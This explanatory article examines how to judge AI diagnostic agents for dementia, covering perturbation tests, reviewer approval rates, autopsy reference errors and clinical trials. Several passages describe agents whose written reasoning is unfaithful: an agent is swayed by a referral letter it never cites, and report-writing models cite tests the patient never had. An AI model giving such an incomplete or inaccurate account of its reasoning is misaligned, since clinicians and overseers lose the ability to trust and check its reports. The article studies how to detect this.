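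The study used Shapley values to measure the influence of each kind of data. A Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when one kind of data is added to each possible combination of the others. A language model received these values in a table and wrote a report of up to 200 words for a memory clinic physician. For 40 patients with complete data, the study withheld every possible combination of the four costly kinds (MRI, PET, CSF and genotype).

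Attribution fidelity was the share of statements about whether a factor raised or lowered the predicted risk that agreed with the table. For instance, a report that listed a patient's MRI as reassuring was wrong if the table showed that the MRI had raised the predicted risk. Language-model judges checked a sample of the reports. On 24 reports that a physician also reviewed, the judges matched the physician-confirmed verdict on whether the report contained such an error 92% of the time.

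Fidelity was between 0.86 and 0.88 for three open-weight models combined in each of four report formats. Even at that level, 57% of reports in the least constrained format had at least one error, because a report contained about nine statements scored for fidelity. The proprietary model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made only two errors in 4,228 statements.

The formats made a much bigger difference to how often the open-weight models cited tests that the prediction model had never received.

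| Format | Instructions to the language model | Sampled reports that cited absent evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Table of influences and a list of the available data, with no statement that anything is missing | 17.5% |
| Explicit | The same, plus the names of the missing data and an instruction to mention them | At most 0.6% |
| Structured | A template with a field for unavailable data | At most 0.6% |
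| Verified | The template, plus a program that checks claims and returns errors for up to three revisions | At most 0.6% |

These percentages leave out statements about whether obtaining a missing test would be worthwhile.

The 17.5% was partly due to the prediction model. Most versions of the model filled each gap with a substitute, such as the average amyloid value, and all of them assigned some credit to the missing data, between 12% and 23% of the total depending on the version. A report that cites the amyloid scan may therefore match both the table and the prediction model even though the patient never had a scan. Reviewers with access to the full record can catch this error because the record doesn't contain the cited test.

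The constrained formats helped mainly by showing the writer what was missing, but they did not improve attribution fidelity. The checking program missed most errors of direction because it recognised few of the relevant statements. In the judged sample, it found 120 statements about direction or ranking, while the judges found 8,615 about direction alone.

The fidelity figures also don't apply directly to reasoning trajectories. These language models were given a table of the right answers and described another model's prediction, whereas an agent explains its own diagnosis without such a table.

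### How to measure what influenced a diagnosis

The organisers of a review can supplement it with perturbation tests, which change one thing in a case and run the system again:

1. Run the unchanged case many times to see how much the diagnosis varies by chance.
2. Remove one finding from every place where it appears. For an agent, this includes the results that its tools return, because a radiologist's report may repeat what a measuring program found.
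3. Reverse the finding, for example by changing a small hippocampus to one of normal size, and update anything that depends on it.
4. Insert a cue that should not matter, such as a different name for the referring clinic.
5. Compare each change in the diagnosis with the weight that the trajectory gives to the finding.

In an invented example, the organisers test the agent on the case of the woman with the referral letter. It gives a 90% probability of Alzheimer's disease and attributes 60% of its decision to the small hippocampus and 40% to poor recall. The organisers run each version of the case 20 times and average the probabilities. As with likelihood ratios, they convert each probability to odds and count how many times removing a finding halves the odds.

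| Removed from the case | Probability of Alzheimer's disease | Odds | Halvings | Measured share | Stated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 9 | – | – | – |
| Small hippocampus | 82% | 4.5 | 1 | 14% | 60% |
| Poor recall | 69% | 2.25 | 2 | 29% | 40% |
| Diagnosis in the referral letter | 36% | 0.56 | 4 | 57% | 0% |

The letter had the most influence, but it does not appear anywhere in the trajectory. Changing the clinic's name moved the average probability by only one point, about as much as rerunning the unchanged case, so the agent does not respond to every edit.

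The organisers then change the letter to say "probable dementia with Lewy bodies". The agent now gives that diagnosis in 13 of 20 runs and cites the patient's slow walking, which was already in the record but which it had not mentioned before. The letter therefore affects the agent's argument as well as its diagnosis. A neurologist who saw either trajectory alone could reasonably approve it.

These tests measure how much each finding influenced the agent, but a neurologist still has to judge how much it should have counted. If the agent had written that it relied mainly on the letter, its written reasoning would have been faithful, and a reviewer could have rejected it for giving the letter too much weight.

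### What can go wrong with these tests

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six language models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the concepts behind each answer, then removed those concepts from the question one at a time. Only 23.3% of removals changed the answer, so most of the cited concepts did not seem necessary. A model's answer can also change by chance, which is easy to mistake for the effect of removing a concept.

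Even that figure may be too high. When the researchers repeated unchanged questions, about 12% of answers differed from the model's usual one. If they used the same settings for the removals, roughly half of the changes they counted could be due to chance. Chance may also explain one of their examples, in which a model changed its answer about a newborn after they removed "DiGeorge syndrome". That term does not appear in the printed summary of the case, and rewording the question without changing its clinical content also changed the answer in one of three attempts.

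A finding can also support a diagnosis even if the diagnosis stays the same without it. A patient with a typical history, poor recall, a small hippocampus and a positive amyloid scan should receive the same diagnosis if any one of these is missing. Easy questions may likewise contain several clues to the same answer, which could explain why cited concepts appeared necessary less often for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%). Bolla and colleagues instead suggest that models reach correct answers through shortcuts. Afolabi and colleagues removed the passage behind one reasoning step at a time, and the answer changed in only about 10% of cases, but the remaining passages may have supported the same answer.

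Probabilities reduce this problem because the probability of a diagnosis can fall even when the diagnosis stays the same. The organisers can also remove related findings together. If removing all evidence of hippocampal atrophy has no effect, the agent's claim to have relied on it is much harder to defend.

Another approach is to edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes to match. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) did this with two models that answer questions about medical images, and found that the written reasoning usually affected the answer. They changed one detail in a model's reasoning, such as the side of the body or the presence of a mass. When the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, the answer followed it in 73.5% of eligible cases for LLaVA-Med and 61.6% for MedGemma. Rewording the text without changing a clinical detail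 rarely altered the answer.

However, the figures fell to 33.3% and 55.9% when Bhowal and colleagues presented the same edited text as outside evidence. Editing the reasoning also can't reveal an influence that the reasoning omits. If a referral letter leads an agent to write an argument for Alzheimer's disease without mentioning the letter, and that argument leads to the diagnosis, the agent will pass this test. To detect the letter's influence, the organisers still have to change the letter itself.

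### When an unfaithful argument still helps

A clinician may not need to know how a system reached its diagnosis. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that for an isolated decision, whether the reader can verify an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful. Suppose an agent suggests normal pressure hydrocephalus because a referral letter mentioned it, but its written argument cites enlarged ventricles and an unsteady walk. The neurologist sees the enlarged ventricles on the MRI and confirms the unsteady walk by examining the patient. These findings support the diagnosis whatever prompted the agent to suggest it.

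A faithful explanation can be less useful than this. "The prediction relied on an average value in place of the missing amyloid scan" may be true, but it gives the neurologist nothing to check in the patient. Other faithful explanations take too long to verify.

The argument holds if the neurologist can check the important claims against the original data in the time available, and can also notice what the agent left out. Noticing omissions is harder. In the invented example, the patient does have a small hippocampus and poor recall, so a neurologist who checks only those claims will confirm a one-sided case for Alzheimer's disease. Asking the agent for the best argument for the main alternative would also bring up the slow walking.

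It does not hold when people use approved trajectories to predict how the system will treat other patients. *In Search of Verifiability* accepts that faithful explanations can help a user learn over time what a system can do. Unfaithful explanations mislead the user about what it can do. For example, a neurologist who has read 50 good arguments based on MRI findings may expect the agent to notice when a scan contradicts the referral letter, even if the agent has been following the letter in every case.

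## Does approval show that the diagnoses are right and the system safe to use?

Neurologists can approve an agent's faithful description of how it reached a diagnosis even when the diagnosis is wrong. Readers cannot work out how often this happens from the overall approval and accuracy rates, because those rates don't show how many of the approved cases were also diagnosed correctly.

Suppose neurologists approve 92 of 100 trajectories, and 80 of the 100 diagnoses match the reference diagnosis. Even if the neurologists approved all 80 trajectories with a correct diagnosis, the other 12 they approved would end in a wrong one. That number could be as high as 20 if they approved every trajectory with a wrong diagnosis.

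| | Best case: approved | Best case: rejected | Worst case: approved | Worst case: rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 80 | 0 | 72 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 12 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Share with a correct diagnosis | 87% | 0% | 78% | 100% |

In the best case, the neurologists rejected only wrong diagnoses. In the worst case, they approved every wrong diagnosis and rejected eight correct ones. The chance that an approved trajectory has a correct diagnosis is therefore between 78% and 87%, compared with 80% before the review. Because the reviewers approved nearly everything, their approval gives a doctor little help in deciding which diagnoses to trust, even in the best case.

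A study should publish all four counts (approvals and rejections of both correct and wrong diagnoses) from reviewers who did not know the reference diagnosis. Readers can then calculate how much a verdict changes the odds that a diagnosis is correct. They can't do this if the sample contains only correct diagnoses, as in the TrustMed-RL review. In the sampling example, the system was right 80% of the time, and neurologists approved 95% of correct diagnoses and 50% of wrong ones. Approval has a likelihood ratio of 95/50 = 1.9, which raises the probability of a correct diagnosis from 80% to 88%. Rejection is rarer but much more informative, with a ratio of 5/50 = 0.1, which lowers the probability from 80% to 29%.

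### Faults in the reasoning behind right and wrong answers

Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability*, collected most of the data needed for such a table. They gave GPT-4, now an old model, diagnostic questions from US medical licensing exams without the answer options. Two internists, both coauthors, then checked the reasoning behind 100 answers for false logic and inaccuracies. They did not see the questions or the correct answers, or know whether GPT-4 had answered correctly.

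The internists found false logic in the reasoning for 65% of the wrong answers and 18% of the correct ones. With this type of prompt, GPT-4 answered 78% of the full set of questions correctly. The following table shows what the internists' rates would give for 100 answers, 78 of them correct.

| | No false logic found | False logic found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 64 | 14 | 78 |
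| Wrong answer | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Share correct | 89% | 50% | 78% |

Answers were more likely to be correct when the reasoning had no visible fault (89%, compared with 78% overall). But two physicians found no false logic in the reasoning behind 35% of the wrong answers, and half of the answers with faulty reasoning were right.

Savage and colleagues also report an average of 0.11 inaccuracies per correct answer, but if 18% of those answers contained at least one, the average must be at least 0.18. The two figures may count different things, or one may be a mistake. If the reported average is right, inaccuracies in the reasoning were a somewhat better sign of a wrong answer than the table suggests.

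Neurologists who review trajectories can compare the text with the patient's record, so they would probably notice more faults than these internists did. Without the record, the internists could not tell whether GPT-4 had misread or ignored a finding. Savage and colleagues chose this design to imitate a doctor who reads an AI system's account of a patient without examining the patient.

An argument with no visible fault is also weaker evidence of a correct diagnosis when the cases are harder. GPT-4 was right in 34% of about 300 challenging cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The internists did not search those answers for faults, but if they had found faults in right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, an argument with no visible fault would have been right about 55% of the time. Approval from equally careful reviewers would therefore be much weaker evidence of a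 correct diagnosis in a clinic for unusual diseases than in an exam.

The style of an argument was an even weaker guide. Savage and colleagues had GPT-4 answer the exam questions in five styles, including listing possible diagnoses, reasoning from physiology and updating probabilities step by step. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 78%, and no style was significantly more or less accurate than ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The probability style, which looks most like the likelihood-ratio method, was the least accurate. One explanation the researchers offer is that GPT-4 may have found its answers in some other way and then written them up in the requested style.

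### Right and wrong arguments can have the same shape

Patel (2026), in *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, compared the structure of reasoning without asking reviewers for a verdict. Five language models each diagnosed 50 difficult cases using three different prompts, producing 750 texts. Each text was then converted into a graph, with points for findings and diagnoses and lines for the relations between them. In one graph, lung nodules and swollen lymph nodes count against idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis and in favour of sarcoidosis. A score from 0 to 1 measured how similar two graphs were.

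The average similarity of two models' graphs for the same case was 0.488 when both diagnoses were correct and 0.484 when both were wrong. This score measures how similar the graphs are, not the quality of the reasoning, and two models can make the same bad argument. The close averages therefore don't show that the reasoning behind right and wrong diagnoses is equally good.

The score also depends very little on medical content. Graphs with randomly shuffled labels scored 0.466, almost as high as the real ones, while two graphs of the same text scored 0.825. Overlap in findings and diagnoses contributed only about 0.3% of the score, and most of the rest came from the form of the graphs. This suggests that right and wrong arguments have a similar structure, since both list findings, propose diagnoses and weigh evidence for and against them. A reviewer who approves a trajectory because it has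 these parts will approve many wrong ones.

Patel also compared how each model reasoned about different patients. Similarity was 0.475 for patients with related diseases and 0.472 for patients with unrelated ones. If models do reason differently about similar patients, reviewers can learn little about the next case from one typical case. But this comparison uses the same crude score, and Patel had no graphs of doctors' reasoning to show what score consistent reasoning would get.

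A system's growing confidence can be equally uninformative about whether its diagnosis is right. The Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a Google system that questions patients by text chat, keeps a working list of diagnoses with probabilities. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, AMIE's confidence rose as a conversation went on, whether or not its final list contained the right diagnosis. The researchers infer that just showing doctors this reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses, although they did not test this.

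### When the reference diagnosis is wrong

These comparisons assume that the reference diagnosis is correct. In dementia, that diagnosis usually comes from doctors, but only an examination of the brain after death can show all the diseases that were present. Studies that compare doctors' diagnoses with autopsy results find that doctors are often wrong about the cause.

In *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Neuropathology Core*, Perrin, Franklin and colleagues (2024) describe the first 100 autopsies from ADNI, the cohort that supplied half the cases Hou and colleagues used to test their agent. Doctors had diagnosed 91 of these people with Alzheimer's disease by the time they died. In 19 of the 91 (21%), the brain had too little Alzheimer's pathology to account for dementia. Of the 76 people who had enough pathology, only four had not received the diagnosis.

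The study reports that autopsy confirmed 79% of diagnoses and calls this figure "specificity", but specificity is the share of people without the disease whom doctors correctly identify as not having it. By the study's counts, that was 5 of 24 people, or 21%. The figure is low partly because ADNI set out to recruit people with Alzheimer's disease, and few people in the autopsy group had any other diagnosis.

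Specificity was much higher in Munich, at 89.5%. *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases* (Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) compared hospital diagnoses with 455 autopsies. Doctors had recognised 77.3% of the Alzheimer's cases, and autopsy confirmed 75.0% of their Alzheimer's diagnoses. Most patients wrongly diagnosed with Alzheimer's had Lewy body disease. The researchers counted a diagnosis as correct if any doctor had made it at any point, so diagnoses from a single visit would have been less accurate. But the autopsies date from 1993 to 2017, before biomarker tests were common, and doctors who use those tests today may do better.

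Results also vary between populations and diseases. *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil* reports a specificity of only 47% for an Alzheimer's diagnosis. *Associations between co‐pathology and diagnostic concordance in neurodegeneration* reports that doctors and pathologists in Amsterdam agreed on the main disease in 158 of 202 patients with dementia (78%). They agreed in 90% of those with Alzheimer's at autopsy and 65% of those with Lewy body disease.

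Many patients have more than one disease, which makes it harder to say what counts as a correct diagnosis. *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes* includes 996 people whom doctors diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease alone at the mild dementia stage. At autopsy, 507 of them had Alzheimer's without Lewy body disease, 371 had both, 30 had only Lewy body disease and 88 had neither. The diagnosis was right in 51% of cases if it had to name every disease the study looked for, and in 88% if Alzheimer's only had to be present.

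### How reviewers and the reference can share an error

Errors in the reference diagnosis do more harm when the system and the reviewers tend to make the same ones. Neurologists learn the same diagnostic criteria as the doctors who made the reference diagnosis, and developers build those criteria into their systems, so the reviewers, the doctors and the system may all mistake the same case of Lewy body disease for Alzheimer's.

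In a hypothetical example, doctors have diagnosed 100 patients with Alzheimer's disease, and autopsy would confirm 79 of the diagnoses, the same share as in ADNI. System A diagnoses Alzheimer's in all 100. System B correctly diagnoses a different disease in 10 of the 21 misdiagnosed patients and Alzheimer's in the other 90.

| | Agreement with the doctors' diagnosis | Agreement with autopsy |
|---|---|---|
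| System A | 100% | 79% |
| System B | 90% | 89% |

A study that uses the doctors' diagnosis as its reference would rank system B second, even though it is the better system. The study's reviewers might also rank it second, because they might reject the ten trajectories in which it departs from the usual interpretation.

The autopsy figures don't show how many of the labels in the study by Hou and colleagues were wrong, because an autopsy mainly reveals the cause of a patient's decline, while the labels mainly record how far it has gone. A separate problem is that doctors base the labels partly on tests of thinking and daily functioning, and the agent received results from the same kinds of test. Its accuracy may therefore partly measure how well it can reapply the doctors' rules to the doctors' data.

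Researchers can rarely wait for autopsies, but they can report accuracy separately for patients whose amyloid and tau tests support the diagnosis. They can also follow patients over time, since a disease often becomes easier to recognise as it progresses. When reviewers reject the reference diagnosis, researchers can list those cases instead of counting them all as errors by the system.

### Doctors with and without the agent

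Even an accurate system may not help the doctors who use it. Hou and colleagues tested this with two neurologists and three radiologists, who diagnosed 100 ADNI cases from the patients' data. The doctors then diagnosed the cases again with the agent's report, which included its diagnosis and confidence.

| Reader | Accuracy without the agent | Accuracy with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Junior neurologist | 69% | 79% |
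| Senior neurologist | 77% | 83% |
| Junior radiologist | 69% | 80% |
| Intermediate radiologist | 71% | 81% |
| Senior radiologist | 76% | 85% |

The median time per case fell from 59.1 to 23.4 seconds. The senior neurologist became about five times faster.

All five doctors worked first without the agent and then with it, on the same day. By the second session they had already seen every case and had practised the task 100 times. Familiarity or practice alone could have made them faster, so the time saving is hard to interpret. The gain in accuracy is more convincing because, unless the doctors learned the correct answers between sessions, remembering a case would mostly have led them to repeat their earlier diagnosis. But they may have corrected careless mistakes on their second look, and the results don't separate those corrections from the agent's effect.

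A better design would have half the doctors start with the agent and would leave several weeks between sessions. Alternatively, each doctor could read half the cases with the agent and the other half without it, so nobody sees a case twice.

It is also unclear whether the agent's reasoning helped the doctors or only its diagnosis did. The agent's accuracy on the whole ADNI cohort ranged from 78.7% to 80.4%, depending on which of eight language models it used. The two junior doctors reached 79% and 80% with its help, about what they would have scored by copying its answer every time. The two senior doctors scored higher, so they may have combined the agent's judgement with their own, although 100 cases are too few to be sure.

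Given their reading times, the doctors probably did not check much of the reasoning. In 23 seconds, a doctor can read a diagnosis and skim the main evidence, but can hardly compare a full report with the scan and the test results. A neurologist on a review panel may spend 15 minutes on one trajectory. A doctor using the same system in a busy clinic can easily miss faults that such a panel would catch, so the panel's approval rate is weak evidence of how safely doctors will use it.

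### Following patients after the diagnosis

The clinic study of AMIE used a stronger reference than the doctors' first impression. In primary care in Boston, 100 adults chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. Eight weeks after the appointment, three internists who had not seen AMIE's output read each patient's records, including later test results and specialists' notes, and agreed on a final diagnosis.

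AMIE's list included the final diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 88 (90%) of the 98 patients who kept their appointment. The match was among the first three suggestions for 73 patients (75%) and came first for 55 (56%). A list of seven can help a doctor who wants ideas to consider, but a system that acted on its first suggestion would have been wrong for 43 patients.

Although the panel was blinded, the final diagnosis was not fully independent of AMIE. The clinic's doctors received AMIE's list before they saw the patient, and the panel then read those doctors' records. Doctors who had read the material said in 57% of their 44 surveys that it had definitely or probably changed what they did. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on clinical judgement that AMIE could have influenced. AMIE's accuracy was slightly higher for these patients than for the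 46 with a confirming test, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the patients without one may have had common illnesses that are easy to recognise. Withholding the list from a random half of the doctors would have shown whether it affected their diagnoses.

Physicians also compared AMIE's lists and treatment plans with those of the clinic's doctors, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or the safety of the plans, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The evaluators guessed the source in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right. That corresponds to about 0.35 on Bang's blinding index, above even the looser cut-off of 0.3 for adequate blinding, so their opinions of AI may have affected the ratings. The researchers describe the blinding as robust because the evaluators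 guessed correctly in only 59% of cases, but that figure includes the cases in which they made no guess.

A supervising physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. By the rule of three, no stops in 100 chats is compatible with a true stop rate of up to 3%. Supervisors stepped in with comments three times, once because AMIE had placed a past operation in the future. The study excluded pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone who needed emergency care. Its results support using AMIE with similar patients under supervision, but they don't show that it is safe for other patients or without supervision.

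### Randomised trials in neurology

Randomised trials avoid the problem of reading order because each doctor works either with the system or without it. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Physician Diagnosis of Neurologic Cases With Large Language Models* describes a trial by Capital Medical University in Beijing with 40 physicians who had at least two years of neurology training. All of them could use search engines and clinical guidelines, and half could also use the university's own language model, so the trial tests what the model adds to the resources doctors already have. The main outcome is how often a doctor's first diagnosis is correct. The registry lists the trial as completed but gives no results.

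With 20 doctors in each group, the trial can detect only a fairly large effect. If doctors' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the difference between the groups has a standard error of 10 × √(2/20), or about 3 points. The trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 9 points.

The same university is running a much larger trial with patients, *Domain-Specific Large Language Model Assistance for Emergency Neurological Diagnosis and Treatment*, which began in June 2026 and is due to enrol 1,360 participants. It randomly assigns doctors to treat adults with acute neurological symptoms either with suggestions from a language model or in the usual way, and compares the quality of the diagnoses after 30 days. This comparison comes much closer to measuring clinical reliability than any review of written reasoning does.

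Because the trial assigns doctors, not patients, the results of patients who share a doctor will probably be correlated. The design effect used for repeated verdicts applies here too. If each doctor treated 20 patients and the correlation were 0.05, the design effect would be 1.95, and 1,360 patients would provide as much information as about 700 independent ones.

A study can also leave out some of the patients for whom a wrong diagnosis is most dangerous. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *application of large language models in emergency neurology* describes a study of 433 patients, with no comparison group, that excluded people who went straight to resuscitation, had unstable vital signs or could not communicate. A good result in the remaining patients would not show that the system is safe for those excluded.

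Even a clearly positive trial would not show whether the written reasoning helped, because doctors in the AI group receive it together with the diagnosis. Adding a third group that sees only the diagnosis would test this. If that group did as well as the group that saw both, the reasoning would have made no measurable difference, regardless of how many neurologists had approved it.

### What regulators and reporting standards ask for

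A 2016 US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. Clear written reasoning can help a developer meet this condition. But the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so an agent that measures the hippocampus on an MRI scan would not qualify, however clear its written reasoning is. Qualifying for the exemption also does not show that the software's diagnoses are right.

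The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI in many medical devices as high-risk and sets separate requirements for accuracy and human oversight. Reasoning that a neurologist can follow may help with oversight, but the developer still has to show that the system is accurate.

Reporting standards are instead meant to ensure that researchers describe their studies fully. STARD-AI applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy, DECIDE-AI to the early use of AI decision support in clinics, and TRIPOD-LLM to studies of language models in health care. The AMIE researchers followed TRIPOD-LLM. None of the three sets a minimum level of performance, so a study can follow one perfectly and still report that a system performs badly.

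Experts' approval of written reasoning does not count as proof of diagnostic performance under any of these laws and standards. An accuracy study that follows STARD-AI has to compare the system's diagnoses with a reference standard and report how many were right and wrong.
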